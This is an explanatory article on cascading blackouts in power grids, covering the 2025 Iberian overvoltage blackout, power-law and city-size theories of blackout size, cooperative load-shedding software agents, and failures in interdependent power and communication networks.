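At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost power. The grid had passed its N-1 checks that morning, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, describes the blackout as Europe's most severe in over 20 years and the first caused by excess voltage.

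Voltage depends on reactive power, the part of the power in an alternating-current grid that flows back and forth without doing any work. Voltage rises where equipment supplies more reactive power than other equipment absorbs. Lines absorb reactive power when heavily loaded and supply it when lightly loaded, so voltage tends to rise when lines carry less power.

Solar output in south-western Spain was high that morning, as on any sunny spring day, and voltage began to fluctuate noticeably at 10:30. After noon, power started to oscillate, in one case between distant parts of the European grid about once every five seconds. Spanish and French operators switched in extra lines and reduced the flow between the two countries. This stopped the oscillations but left the lines more lightly loaded, and voltage rose, though it stayed within the permitted range. Operators usually lower voltage by connecting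 shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power. Spanish operators switch these by hand and had disconnected some when the oscillations pulled voltage down. At 12:32, about 58% of the reactor capacity was connected, and there was no time to connect the rest.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer serving generators in Granada trips, removing 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants in Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
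| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, removing 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, and Spain and Portugal lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link stops exporting to France |
| 12:33:29 | Spain and Portugal are fully blacked out |

Spain had lost about 2.5 gigawatts of generation by 12:33:18, before any generator in Portugal disconnected. The panel's slides on its earlier factual findings, ESIG's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), show that overvoltage protection tripped the first transformer while the transmission grid beside it was at 417.9 kilovolts, below Spain's upper limit of 435.

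Each disconnection made the next more likely. Spanish rules required wind and solar plants to absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. When a plant tripped, it stopped absorbing reactive power, so voltage rose at the plants still running and their relays disconnected them too. Conventional power stations were supposed to hold voltage down, but the rules didn't specify how quickly they had to respond, and a station that fell short faced no financial penalty. In its account of the factual findings, T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* reports that some plants also had relays set to trip at voltages they should have tolerated, but that the panel could not establish the cause of most of the early trips.

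The last line of defence was automatic load shedding, which disconnects customers when there is too little generation. It worked as designed but could not stop a cascade driven by overvoltage, because customers' equipment absorbs reactive power and disconnecting it removes some of the absorption the grid needs.

In Spain, generators disconnected because voltage was too high, and lightly loaded lines contributed to the problem. This differs from a line-overload cascade, in which lines fail because they carry too much and spare capacity on other lines helps. The Spanish plants shared a control rule, much as AT&T's switches shared a program in 1990. The grid lacked negative feedback on voltage, meaning equipment that automatically absorbs more reactive power as voltage rises. According to Power Magazine, the panel's simulations indicate that a larger margin of reactive power could have prevented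 the cascade. The panel names no single root cause.

### How large blackouts are

In their 2007 paper, Dobson and colleagues collected size distributions from several countries. Their main source was the North American Electric Reliability Council's record of blackouts from 1984 to 1998. Large blackouts in every country were much more common than an exponential distribution would allow, and the sizes roughly followed a power law:

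| Data | Measure of size | Exponent α | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | Various | 1.3 to 2.0 | Not given |
| Sweden | Energy not supplied | 1.6 | Not given |
| Norway | Power lost | 1.7 | Not given |
| New Zealand | Energy not supplied | 1.6 | Not given |
| China | Energy not supplied | 1.8 | Not given |
| China | Power lost | 1.9 | Not given |
| United States, 1984–2002 (Clauset and colleagues) | Customers affected | 2.3 | 0.3 |
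| United States, 2002–2018 (Nesti and colleagues) | Customers affected | 2.31 | 0.08 |

The difference between the last two rows and the others matters because a power law has a finite mean only if α is above 2. Part of the gap may arise because the studies measure size differently, in customers, power or energy. Part probably comes from the method, since the older exponents are often the slope of a line on a logarithmic plot, whereas the last two are maximum-likelihood estimates from the tail alone. Nesti and colleagues say that fitting all the data pushes the estimate into the range with no finite mean. Their own fit, to the tail only, uses 448 blackouts that each affected more than about 140,000 customers, and it passes the test that Clauset and colleagues recommend.

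If cost is proportional to size, blackouts of 1 million to 10 million customers cost about two and a half times as much in total as those of 100,000 to 1 million when the power-law exponent α is 1.6, but only about half as much when α is 2.3. *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk* (Carreras, Newman and Dobson, 2016) reports that large blackouts on the western grid carried more risk than medium ones, and that the average size varied a lot from year to year.

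### Rising demand and repairs

Dobson and colleagues explain the power law by self-organised criticality. In their account, demand for electricity grows by about 2% a year, which reduces the grid's spare capacity. Engineers add capacity after blackouts by upgrading the lines involved. When the grid has plenty of spare capacity, blackouts are rare, so engineers make few upgrades and growing demand uses up the margin. When it has too little, frequent blackouts lead to many upgrades. Together, growing demand and upgrades should hold the grid near a critical point, much as the arrival and departure of grains do in a sandpile.

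OPA is a simulation of power-grid blackouts, named after the institutions that built it. When demand rises and capacities stay fixed, the average simulated blackout stays small up to a critical loading and then grows sharply. Near that loading, blackout sizes follow a power law. A more realistic model from the University of Manchester, with 1,000 nodes, has a similar critical loading.

The second test lets the grid evolve. In each round, OPA raises demand slightly and knocks out random lines. It then calculates the cheapest way to meet demand, cutting off customers only if necessary. Any line that reaches its limit under the new plan may fail, and OPA recalculates after any failures until no more lines fail. After a blackout, the lines involved get slightly more capacity. Average line loading settled at about 70%. On two test networks, blackout sizes followed a power law resembling the North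 American record, but only when the model coordinated new generators with the line upgrades.

This shows that growth and repair can produce the observed pattern, but not that they do so on real grids. Dobson and colleagues say it is an open question how close real grids are to this equilibrium. They also note that Stubna and Fowler fitted the same North American data with highly optimised tolerance, and that the fit improved when the model let designers misallocate some resources.

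Studies of the timing of blackouts also disagree about whether a sandpile is a good model for them. Carreras, Newman and colleagues (2004), in *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series of Electric Power System Blackouts*, found moderate correlations over long periods in 15 years of data, and a sandpile model produced results of the same form. Weron and Simonsen (2005), in *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions*, examined 19 years of data. They found that the number of blackouts varied with the season and that long gaps between blackouts were more common than they would be under an exponential distribution, and concluded that the sandpile is a questionable model.

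If the self-organisation account is right, preventing small blackouts can make large ones more common. In one OPA experiment, operators became better at resolving overloads that involved fewer than ten lines. Small blackouts became rarer and so prompted fewer upgrades, and after the grid had readjusted there were more large blackouts than before. Noël and colleagues found a similar effect when they suppressed cascades in a sandpile model.

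### City sizes

Nesti and colleagues have a simpler explanation that doesn't require the grid to be near a critical point. They argue that blackout sizes follow a power law because city populations do.

When a cascade splits the grid, some part is left without enough generation. The size of the shortage depends on how many people live there, and the largest city usually accounts for most of them. An extremely large sum of independent power-law quantities nearly always comes from one enormous term rather than many moderately large ones. Probability theorists call this the principle of a single big jump.

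The model assumes that planners spread generation as evenly as they can across n cities and size each line in proportion to the flow they expect on it. Consider one city with demand y, so large that the other cities' demand is negligible. Let f be the loading factor, the fraction of its limit at which each line normally operates, and let m be the number of nodes still connected to the city when the cascade ends. The blackout size S is then

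S = f × y × (n - m)/n

In the six-node example, f is 0.9, y is 240 MW and four nodes stay connected, so S = 0.9 × 240 × 2/6 = 72 MW. Making the city ten times larger would multiply every flow and limit by ten. The same lines would trip in the same order, and the blackout would be ten times larger. Blackout sizes therefore have the same exponent as city sizes, and the topology affects only how often blackouts of a given size occur.

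In American data, the power-law exponent for city populations (2.37 ± 0.08 in the 2000 census) is close to the exponent for blackouts (2.31). The paper gives these as 1.37 and 1.31 because it uses the exponent for the probability of exceeding a given size. In simulations, drawing city sizes from a uniform distribution instead of a power law removed the heavy tail from blackout sizes.

A match between two exponents is only suggestive, because many quantities have exponents near 2.3. The theory also treats city sizes as random, while in a real country they are fixed and only the place of the first failure varies. According to Nesti and colleagues, a fixed grid needs about 10,000 nodes before the power law appears. Their model of the German grid, which has fewer than 600 nodes, did not produce one. The power laws reported for Norway and New Zealand, which have far smaller populations than Germany,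 are therefore hard to reconcile with the theory, although those fits had no error bars.

The original proof required one line to be the most overloaded at every step. In *Scale-Free Cascading Failures*, Janicka, Sloothaak and Vlasiou (2024) constructed a network in which two lines tie. They then added a rule for breaking ties and proved the result for every simple connected graph, meaning any network in one piece with at most one line between two nodes and no line from a node to itself. The result applies to cascades that split the network. They also consider the statistical evidence that real grids organise themselves insufficient.

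*Heavy Tails in Dynamic Flow Networks* (Janicka, Sloothaak and colleagues, January 2026) extended the argument to networks that carry other things, such as road traffic. In its model, the cost of a cascade can grow as city size raised to a power δ, which changes the exponent from α to 1 + (α-1)/δ. If cost grew as the square of city size, for example, the American exponent of 2.37 would become about 1.7, and the mean cost would be infinite.

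### What could separate the two explanations

Both explanations predict a power law, so more data of the same kind on blackout sizes would do little to distinguish them. Records of how each blackout unfolded would be more useful, because a large blackout builds up from many small losses under a branching process, while a few disconnections account for most of it under the city-size theory. In the German simulations, 90% of blackouts involved a single disconnection, even with lines at 90% of their limits. The utility records that Dobson and colleagues analysed in 2015 list line outages minute by minute, but a test would also need the number of customers who lost power at each stage.

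The number of lines that trip is another possible test. A critical branching process directly produces a power law in this number. City sizes could explain a power law in customers affected, but there is no obvious reason they would produce one in tripped lines. Dobson and colleagues cite 20 years of North American data in which several heavy-tailed distributions fitted the number of simultaneous line failures reasonably well. This favours some role for cascading, although a heavy tail is weaker evidence than a power law.

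The theories also make different predictions about loading. If the grid must be near a critical point, the power law should weaken when lines are lightly loaded. If city sizes are responsible, the exponent should stay the same at any loading. Researchers could compare blackouts from periods of high and low demand, or from countries whose city-size exponents differ. They could also study grids where demand stopped growing for many years, since the lack of growth would remove one of the two pressures in the self-organisation account.

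The answer would affect what to spend money on. In the city-size model, lowering the loading factor from 0.9 to 0.7 makes blackouts above any given large size only about 29% rarer, provided the same lines still trip. Nesti and colleagues therefore doubt that upgrading the network is the best investment and suggest local generation and storage, which help customers get through a blackout. Dobson and colleagues would expect an upgrade to help at first, until growing demand used up the benefit.

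Both theories could be partly right. City sizes might determine the exponent for customers affected, while loading determines how often a failure spreads far enough to split the grid.

### Which lines fail

Neither explanation shows which lines are likely to fail. Many network studies have studied that question through topology, using the load model that Adilson Motter and Ying-Cheng Lai published in 2002. In this model, which Valdez and colleagues review, every node has a fixed percentage of spare capacity. The model assumes that traffic between every pair of nodes takes the shortest path, so a node's load is the number of shortest paths through it. When a node fails, the model recalculates all the paths, removes any overloaded nodes and repeats the process.

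Electricity spreads over all available paths, not just the shortest one, so an overload can appear on a line that no shortest-path calculation would identify. Cascade sizes in the Motter–Lai model bear little resemblance to those of real blackouts. In *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid*, most networks either survived almost intact or fell apart. Cascade sizes approximately followed a power law only in small networks with barely enough links to stay connected.

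Models of physical flow need much more data. For *Small vulnerable sets determine large network cascades in power grids*, Yang, Nishikawa and Motter (2017) obtained data on the grid of the United States and southern Canada, which has more than 100,000 lines, under 46 combinations of year, season and demand. In each simulation they removed three random lines, calculated the new flows, and let overloaded lines heat up until one failed. They then recalculated the flows and repeated the process. The resulting cascade sizes agreed with outage records from the Bonneville Power Administration, a utility in the American north-west.

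Only 10.8% of the links between locations failed from overload or a similar cause under any of the conditions, and a fifth of those links accounted for about 85% of such failures. Under any one condition, an average of 48 of the 7,637 lines in Texas (about 0.6%) were vulnerable. Many more lines lost power only because failures elsewhere had cut them off.

The vulnerable lines were mostly in the densely connected core of the network. A line on a dead-end branch is fairly safe because no rerouted power can pass through it. A line in the core runs parallel to many other routes and can receive extra power when any of them fails. *Vulnerability and co-susceptibility determine the size of network cascades* (2017), by the same three researchers, adds that certain lines tend to fail together, often in surprisingly large groups.

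This partly explains why similar disturbances have such different effects. Cascades that cut off at least 300 MW tended to start with failures close to one another and to a vulnerable line. Yang and colleagues compare the vulnerable lines to the people in Granovetter-style models who need only a little encouragement to join in. The set of vulnerable lines also changes with conditions, and average cascade size varied by a factor of 10 to 100 across those conditions. The loss of the same three lines might therefore do nothing on one day and cause a large blackout on another.

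OPA, the main version of the city-size model, and the study by Yang and colleagues all use a standard simplification that treats voltage as the same everywhere on the grid. They therefore cannot reproduce a cascade like the Iberian one, in which the failure spread from plant to plant through changes in voltage.

Yang and colleagues suggest strengthening the lines that have failed from overload before, but not those that only lost power, because without intervention the same few lines are likely to overload again. They warn that adding capacity to these lines could make others vulnerable. Their proposal is similar to the upgrade rule in OPA, where repairs after each blackout, combined with growing demand, keep bringing the grid back to its critical point.

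## Software agents that cooperate to contain blackouts

Strengthening power lines takes years, but many cascades leave a few seconds or minutes in which someone could stop them. On 2 July 1996, a cascade cut off 2 million customers in the western United States. The same disturbance happened the next day, but operators disconnected most of Boise, Idaho, and the blackout was far smaller. After a line failed in September 2003, Italian and Swiss operators agreed to reduce Italy's power imports, but they didn't start until about 20 minutes after the failure, too late to prevent a blackout across almost all of Italy.

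Engineers at Carnegie Mellon University proposed giving such decisions to software. Hines, Liao and colleagues (2005) outlined the idea, and Hines and Talukdar (2007) developed it into a full design in *Controlling cascading failures with cooperative autonomous agents*. In this design, each node of the grid has an autonomous agent that can shed load or reduce a power station's output. The agents try to remove overloads before protective relays trip more lines.

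The agents often have time to intervene because relays wait before acting. A backup relay that responds to severe overloads waits one to two seconds, and a moderately overloaded line may take minutes to sag into a tree. In one of the 1996 blackouts, lines stayed overloaded for 22 seconds before a rapid series of trips began.

### Planning a few seconds ahead

The agents use model predictive control, which repeats four steps:

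1. Measure the current state of the grid.
2. Predict how possible cuts would change it over the next few seconds.
3. Find the cheapest sequence of cuts that removes the overloads by the end of that period.
4. Make only the first cut in the sequence, then start again with new measurements.

Replanning every time corrects for errors in the model, much as a driver on ice steers a little and watches how the car responds before steering again.

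The version of the controller in *Reciprocally altruistic agents for the mitigation of cascading failures in power grids* (Hines and Talukdar, 2009) minimises Σ ρ^k (c_k + r_k) over the steps k of the plan. Here c_k is the cost of the cuts, r_k is a penalty for currents that are too high or voltages that are too low, and ρ is a discount factor that gives later steps less weight. The controller predicts currents and voltages using x_(k+1) = x_k + BΔu_k, where x lists the currents and voltages, Δu lists the controller's changes, and B gives the effect of each change on each current and voltage.

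Hines (2007), in *A Decentralized Approach to Reducing the Social Costs of Cascading Failures*, demonstrates this with a single controller that has data on the whole grid. After a disturbance, the most overloaded line was at 163% of its limit. The controller cut 43, 25, 25 and 8 MW of load in successive seconds, along with some generation, and the highest line loading fell to 134%, 121%, 103% and 100%. The simulated relays let a line run 30% over its limit for five seconds, so a line 63% over would have tripped after about 2.4 seconds.

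### One agent at every node

Estimating the state of a large grid can take a central controller more than 30 seconds. Distributed model predictive control divides the problem among the agents. Each agent plans cuts for its own node and for those around it, but carries out only its own part of the plan. Its data become less detailed with distance:

| Part of the grid | Data the agent has | What the agent assumes |
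|---|---|---|
| Its own node | Direct measurements | It alone controls the load and generation here |
| Local neighbourhood, one to six links away in the tests | Constant measurements from the agents there | They will make the best cuts |
| Extended neighbourhood, up to ten links away | Daily or weekly estimates of load and generation, plus overloads that other agents report | They will make the best cuts |
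| Everywhere else | A map of the network | All lines are working and nobody makes any cuts |

A cooperating agent minimises f_a + Σ f_b, its own cost plus the sum of its neighbours' costs, whereas a selfish agent would minimise only f_a. It also treats the limits on its neighbours' lines as its own. It will therefore disconnect its own customers if that reduces its neighbours' costs by more than it raises its own. Hines and Talukdar call this reciprocal altruism, a term from biology for help that others return, as when vampire bats share blood with hungry companions. The software agents reciprocate because their designers program them to.

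If every agent had perfect information and included every other agent's costs in its decisions, those decisions would be the best possible for the whole grid. But each agent would then have to send its data to every other agent, which would take 89,700 messages per round for 300 agents and about 2.5 billion for the 50,000 nodes of the eastern US grid.

### How partial information misleads the agents

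Suppose a power station, whose output follows demand, supplies 120 MW to towns A and B over a line with a limit of 100 MW. Disconnecting customers costs $500 per MW in A and $1,000 per MW in B. The best response is to cut 20 MW in A, which costs $10,000.

The agents cut too little if the line is in the neighbourhood of B's agent but not of A's. B's agent calculates that A should make the cut, so it does nothing. A's agent has no data on the overload, so it does nothing either, and the line trips.

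The two agents cut too much load if both have data about the line but each has an old record showing that the other town has no load left to cut. Each then cuts 20 MW, and the flow on the line drops to 80 MW.

The agents can also work against each other. Suppose B gets another 30 MW from a small power station, over a second line with a limit of 20 MW. The small station's agent has no data on the main line and cuts its station's output by 10 MW. This brings the second line down to its limit, but the towns now draw 10 MW more over the main line. Even after A cuts 20 MW, the main line is back at 110 MW.

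The agents negotiate to avoid such mistakes. Each compares its plan with those of the agents it expects to make cuts. If the plans differ, the agents exchange recent measurements and recalculate. In the first case, A's agent would get the missing data from B's agent and cut 20 MW. In the last case, the agents would find that A needs to cut 30 MW, which would cost $15,000.

Hines tested the agents on the same disturbance that the single controller had handled by cutting 101 MW of load at a total cost of $46,486. Agents that shared goals and measurements but did not negotiate cut 110 MW, at a cost 40% higher than the controller's. With negotiation they cut 103 MW and the cost was only 7% higher than the controller's, but they sent about 32 times as much data. Information from distant parts of the network also helped keep the cost down. In another test without negotiation, reducing the extended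 neighbourhood from ten links to seven raised the cost from $66,785 to $141,753, and the agents cut 613 MW of generation instead of 143 MW.

### Results on simulated grids

Hines and Talukdar (2007) ran 771 simulations on a standard 118-node test grid, each starting with the loss of two lines. They ran each simulation twice, once with agents that negotiated and once with agents that acted alone. The negotiating agents did much better. In a typical case, they removed the overload in four steps, while agents acting alone failed to remove it in the time allowed.

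A harder test used ten heavily loaded versions of a 300-node grid, with ten disturbances for each. Between 4 and 15 lines failed at once. Without the agents, the cascades cost between $39 and $147 million, with a mean of $5.6 million. The thesis compares mean cascade sizes:

| Control | Radius of local neighbourhood | Mean cascade size |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 32.6% |
| Agents without negotiation | 1 link | 10.0% |
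| Agents without negotiation | 2 links | 9.7% |
| Agents without negotiation | 3 links | 4.3% |
| Agents without negotiation | 4 links | 6.1% |
| Agents without negotiation | 5 links | 8.1% |
| Agents with negotiation | 1, 2 or 3 links | 4.1% |
| One controller with all the data | Whole grid | 3.1% |

The thesis gives these sizes as shares of the cost of a total blackout, whereas the 2009 paper gives 32.6% as the share of demand lost. The unit is therefore uncertain, but the ranking is the same either way.

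The negotiating agents achieved about 97% of the reduction that the all-seeing controller did. But a single total blackout among 100 cases adds one percentage point to the mean, so one case could account for the difference between the agents' 4.1% and the controller's 3.1%. A few cases could also explain why agents without negotiation did worse when their neighbourhoods grew beyond three links. The drop from 32.6% is too large for a few cases to explain.

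In a few of the 100 cases, the agents caused a large blackout that would not have happened without them. Hines cannot rule this out on a real grid, and wants a proof or very strong evidence before anyone uses the method.

He also ran the agents in real time, as separate programs on a cluster of 40 computers. The agents had 0.8 seconds of each second to calculate and negotiate. In the run he reports, two more lines tripped before they removed the overloads.

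### Fast cascades, lost messages and false reports

Hines and Talukdar expect the agents to do little against cascades that take less than a second, which usually involve generators swinging out of step. The agents might even spread such a cascade, so each would need a way to detect that conditions are changing too fast for it. The simulations leave out most of the physics of generator swings, so they cannot show how the agents would affect these cascades.

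The agents would probably not have stopped the Iberian blackout either. The 2009 version penalises low voltage but not high voltage, so the agents would have had no reason to respond to the excess voltage that drove the cascade.

Old data about distant nodes should do only limited harm. The simulations included typical errors of 15% in the estimates of distant load and generation. Hines also found, in a simplified model, that the effect of a change at one node on another falls roughly exponentially with the number of links between them. The effect falls more slowly in networks with large hubs, so these networks are harder to control this way. The assumption that distant lines are working is more worrying, because it is most likely to be wrong during a cascade.

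An agent that stops receiving messages has to use old or default values. Hines suggests discarding late messages instead of resending them, because old measurements are of little use in an emergency. Parandehgheibi, Hay and Modiano (2015) point out in *Mitigating cascading failures in interdependent power grids and communication networks* that the communication network also needs electricity from the grid. A blackout may therefore cut off the messages needed to contain it.

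The simulations assume that every agent works properly and reports honestly. Hines and Talukdar warn that a grid operator could protect its own customers by exaggerating the cost of disconnecting them. If A claimed a cost of $2,000 per MW instead of $500, the agents would disconnect customers in B, and the real cost would double to $20,000. Hines and Talukdar suggest starting with the same cost per MW everywhere, but then the agents could not give priority to a hospital. A faulty sensor could cause similar harm by reporting an overload that does not exist.

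### Simpler rules already in use

Grids already have automatic defences that need little or no communication. A common one is low-frequency load shedding. When demand exceeds generation, generators slow down and the frequency of the alternating current falls. Relays then disconnect blocks of customers at preset frequencies, starting at about 49 hertz in continental Europe, where the normal frequency is 50.

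Frequency is nearly the same throughout a connected grid, so every relay can detect an overall shortage without any messages. But relays can't use it to identify which lines are overloaded. In the example of the two towns, generation matches demand and the frequency is normal, so the relays would disconnect nobody and the line would trip.

Another defence is planned splitting, in which operators or automatic equipment open selected lines to divide the grid into islands. A failure in one island then cannot overload lines in another, but an island with too little generation can no longer import power and has to shed load. One method of choosing the islands groups generators whose phase angles (their positions in the alternating-current cycle) move together. A milder version of splitting opens only enough lines to leave the regions connected without loops between them, which keeps the effects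 of a line failure within one region.

Many grids also have special protection schemes, which are prearranged responses to particular failures, such as disconnecting a certain generator when a certain line trips. They act quickly, but they can make a blackout worse if their designers did not expect the failure.

The simulations do not show that the agents are better than a good combination of these defences, because the case without agents included only crude low-frequency load shedding. This cut load and generation by 25% each time the simulator could not find a workable power flow.

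Bienstock's *Optimal Control of Cascading Power Grid Failures* describes a method in which a computer calculates a simple load-shedding rule when a cascade starts, and the grid then applies the rule to overloads as they appear. Each cut in load is a fixed amount plus a multiple of measured quantities such as the overload. Bienstock tested the method in simulation on a snapshot of the eastern US grid, which is far larger than the 300-node test grid.

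The agents have a scaling problem on larger grids. The average node has about 208 others within ten links on the 300-node grid, but about 1,000 on several real American grids. Hines concludes that the extended neighbourhood may need a different definition.

### Costs and the grid's spare capacity

Hines and Talukdar estimated in 2007 that agents for the whole eastern US grid would cost $850 million, or $68 million a year. They put the cost of large blackouts at $800 million a year, so halving their frequency would save $400 million a year. The thesis puts the cost of blackouts much lower, at $230 million a year for the entire country. Halving that would save $115 million a year, which still exceeds the annual cost of the agents but leaves less room for error.

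The savings also depend on how operators respond. Hines and Talukdar list heavier use of existing lines as a second benefit, since operators currently keep capacity in reserve for disturbances. But heavier use would use up some of the safety margin that the agents provide. Dobson and colleagues found a similar effect in their blackout simulations, where better handling of small overloads eventually led to more large blackouts. The tests of the agents could not detect such an effect because they kept demand and line capacities fixed.

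In *Cascading failures in power grids*, Hines, Balasubramaniam and Cotilla-Sanchez (2009) consider it unlikely that blackouts will ever be eliminated. They recommend combining reciprocal altruism with "survivability", which means keeping essential services running when the grid fails.

For a first field trial, Hines proposes installing agents at a few substations to record their decisions without carrying them out. If that went well, the agents could make real cuts, but perhaps only one or two rounds after each overload.

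## Power and communication networks that depend on each other

Software agents that keep blackouts from spreading send their messages over a communication network, which runs on electricity. The grid and the communication network are therefore interdependent, meaning that nodes in each need nodes in the other to work. In the best-known model of such networks, a coupled pair collapses abruptly and after much less damage than a single network.

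### How a failure goes back and forth

In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2010) model two networks of equal size, such as power stations and the communication nodes that control them. Each node has one partner in the other network. A node fails if its partner fails or if it loses its connection to the largest connected part of its own network. This second condition assumes that small fragments cannot function, and it comes from percolation theory, which studies when a network stays largely connected after losing nodes.

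Suppose there are eight towns, each with a power station and a communication node that need each other. Power lines connect the towns in the order 1-2-3-4-5-6-7-8, and communication cables connect them in the order 5-1-2-7-3-4-6-8. Then the power station in town 2 fails:

| Round | Network | Nodes that fail at the start | Parts that remain | Nodes cut off from the largest part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
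| 1 | Power | 2 | 1 and 3-4-5-6-7-8 | 1 |
| 2 | Communication | 1, 2 | 5 and 7-3-4-6-8 | 5 |
| 3 | Power | 5 | 3-4 and 6-7-8 | 3, 4 |
| 4 | Communication | 3, 4 | 7 and 6-8 | 7 |
| 5 | Power | 7 | 6 and 8 | No two stations are still connected |

Without the dependencies, the power network would have lost towns 1 and 2 and kept the other six. The damage keeps growing because the two networks connect the towns differently, so a loss at the edge of one network can leave a gap in the middle of the other. If the cables had followed the power lines, the cascade would have stopped at towns 1 and 2.

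### Why the collapse is abrupt

For large random networks, a short equation gives the outcome. Let k be the average number of links per node, p the share of nodes that survive the first blow, and w the share still working at the end. The chance that a node has no link to the working part is e^(-kw). In a single network, a node works if it survived and has at least one such link, so

w = p(1 - e^(-kw))

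In a coupled pair, the node's partner needs a link to the working part of its own network too, so

w = p(1 - e^(-kw))²

When w is small, 1 - e^(-kw) is roughly kw. In a single network, a small working part can sustain itself as long as pk is above 1, and it shrinks smoothly to nothing as p falls to 1/k. In the coupled pair, the right-hand side is roughly p(kw)², which is much smaller than w when w is small. A small working part cannot sustain itself, so either a large part of the pair works or none of it does. Buldyrev and colleagues calculate that the pair collapses when p falls below 2.4554/k.

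With an average of four links per node, the threshold is 25% for a single network and about 61% for a coupled pair. Solving the equations for several values of p gives:

| Nodes that survive the first blow | Still working in a single network | Still working in a coupled pair |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 87% | 84% |
| 70% | 65% | 56% |
| 62% | 55% | 37% |
| 61% | 54% | 0% |
| 30% | 9% | 0% |
| 25% | 0% | 0% |

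About 31% of the pair still works at the threshold, but nothing works just below it. An operator would get little warning, since the pair does almost as well as a single network when the damage is light. The drop is this sharp only in very large networks. In simulations with 1,000 nodes per network, some pairs held together slightly below the threshold and others collapsed slightly above it.

### Why hubs can become a weakness

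Hubs protect a single network against random losses, because most losses hit nodes with few links and the hubs keep the rest connected. If the share of nodes with k links falls off as k^(-γ) and γ is 3 or less, a very large network keeps a connected core however many nodes it loses at random.

In a coupled pair of networks, a hub with 1,000 links may depend on a partner with only one. If the partner loses that link, both fail. A network with large hubs also has more poorly connected nodes than an evenly linked network with the same average number of links, so more nodes have weak partners. Buldyrev and colleagues found that coupled networks with broader distributions of links needed a larger share of their nodes to survive the initial failure in order to keep working, the opposite of what happens in a single network.

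This result depends on pairing nodes at random. *Interdependent networks with correlated degrees of mutually dependent nodes* (Buldyrev, Shere and Cwilich, 2010) instead pairs nodes with the same number of links. With an average of three links per node, two random networks then need 65% of their nodes to survive, compared with 82% under random pairing. Networks with γ = 3 need only about 35%, and below γ = 3 the threshold disappears. Matched pairing is probably closer to real infrastructure, because a big city tends to have both a major substation and a major telephone exchange.

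### Links that let networks share load

A power line between two grids differs from a dependency because it lets one grid pass load to the other. Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011) studied such links in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* by connecting two sandpile models, in which overloaded nodes pass grains to their neighbours. Each network had 2,000 nodes, and each node had three links within its own network and some probability of a link to the other.

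Raising this probability from 0.001 to about 0.075 cut the chance of a cascade with more than 1,000 topplings in a given network by about 70%. Most cascades are small, so the other network usually absorbed the grains that crossed over. Beyond that point, large cascades became more common again because grains returned more easily and cascades that began in the other network spread across. Each new link also raised the capacity of the nodes at its ends, so the networks held more sand to feed a large cascade.

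Adding links between the two networks increased the size of the largest cascades across both combined. These cascades did not grow noticeably when Brummitt and colleagues redirected existing links instead, so the extra stored load seems to be the main cause. A grid owner who wants to protect only its own customers might therefore build connections that make the worst blackouts larger for everyone. *Sandpile cascades on interacting tree-like networks* (2010) recommends adding links to reduce large cascades in one network, but removing them to reduce large cascades in both.

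The owners of two connected networks may want different numbers of links between them. When one network had three internal links per node and the other had four, the best probability of a link between the networks was about 0.05 for the first, which had less capacity, and 0.3 for the second, because cascades passing from the second to the first are larger than those passing back.

Turalska, Burghardt and colleagues (2019) found in *Cascading failures in scale-free interdependent networks* that connecting the hubs of one sandpile network to the hubs of another significantly reduces large cascades, but only if each network has a few very large hubs and its well-connected nodes tend to link to one another.

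### Communication that stops cascades

In the model of Buldyrev and colleagues, a communication node can pass on a failure but does nothing useful for the grid, so dependencies can only do harm. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, modeled a communication network that also helps the grid. Their co-author Paul Hines had earlier designed the cooperating agents for power grids.

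They used a model of the Polish grid with 2,383 nodes, and built the communication network by copying the grid and rewiring 10% of the copy. Once a simulated minute, a control centre collected power flows from every node it could reach and calculated the smallest cuts in load and generation that would remove the overloads. The researchers disabled a random 5% of nodes and varied the share of grid nodes connected to the communication network. They compared four sets of rules:

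| Model | When a grid node loses power | When a communication node fails | Effect of more connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules of Buldyrev and colleagues | Its communication node fails | Its grid node fails | Harmful |
| "Ideal" smart grid | Batteries keep communication running | Does not occur | Helpful |
| "Non-ideal" smart grid | Its communication node may fail, with a probability equal to the share of load cut | The control centre loses contact, but power keeps flowing | Helpful |
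| "Vulnerable" smart grid | Same as in the non-ideal version | Load and generation at the grid node disconnect at once | Harmful |

In simulations by Korkali and colleagues, more connections between the power and communication networks helped whenever a grid node could keep running without communication, even if blackouts knocked out some of the communication nodes. They consider the version in which grid nodes fail without communication unrealistic, because engineers try to prevent this kind of dependency. However, their simulated control centre never sends a wrong command, whereas a real one might. They also acknowledge that automation could let a cyber-attack reach more of the grid.

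### The Italian blackout of 2003

The blackout of 28 September 2003 cut off power to more than 56 million people in Italy and parts of Switzerland, by Johnson's count. Buldyrev and colleagues present it as a real example of their model. In their account, power stations shut down, communication nodes failed as a result, and those failures shut down more power stations.

The official investigation does not support that last step. The *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004), by UCTE, the association of continental Europe's grid operators, describes a cascade within the power grid. At 03:01 a heavily loaded Swiss line sagged too close to a tree and tripped. This overloaded a second Swiss line, which did the same at 03:25. Within about 12 seconds, the remaining lines into Italy had disconnected, leaving the country 6,646 MW short, roughly a quarter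 of its demand.

Relays then disconnected about 10,900 MW of pumps and customers, more than the original shortage. But generators supplying about 7,500 MW also tripped. Two and a half minutes after the separation, the frequency fell to 47.5 hertz, at which most of the remaining generators shut down to prevent damage. The causes UCTE lists for the shutdown of 62 thermal generating units include low frequency, low voltage and overheated exhaust gases, but not loss of communication.

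The telephones also worked during the 24 minutes in which operators could have prevented the collapse. The Swiss coordination centre called Rome once, ten minutes after the first line failed, and asked it to reduce imports by only 300 MW.

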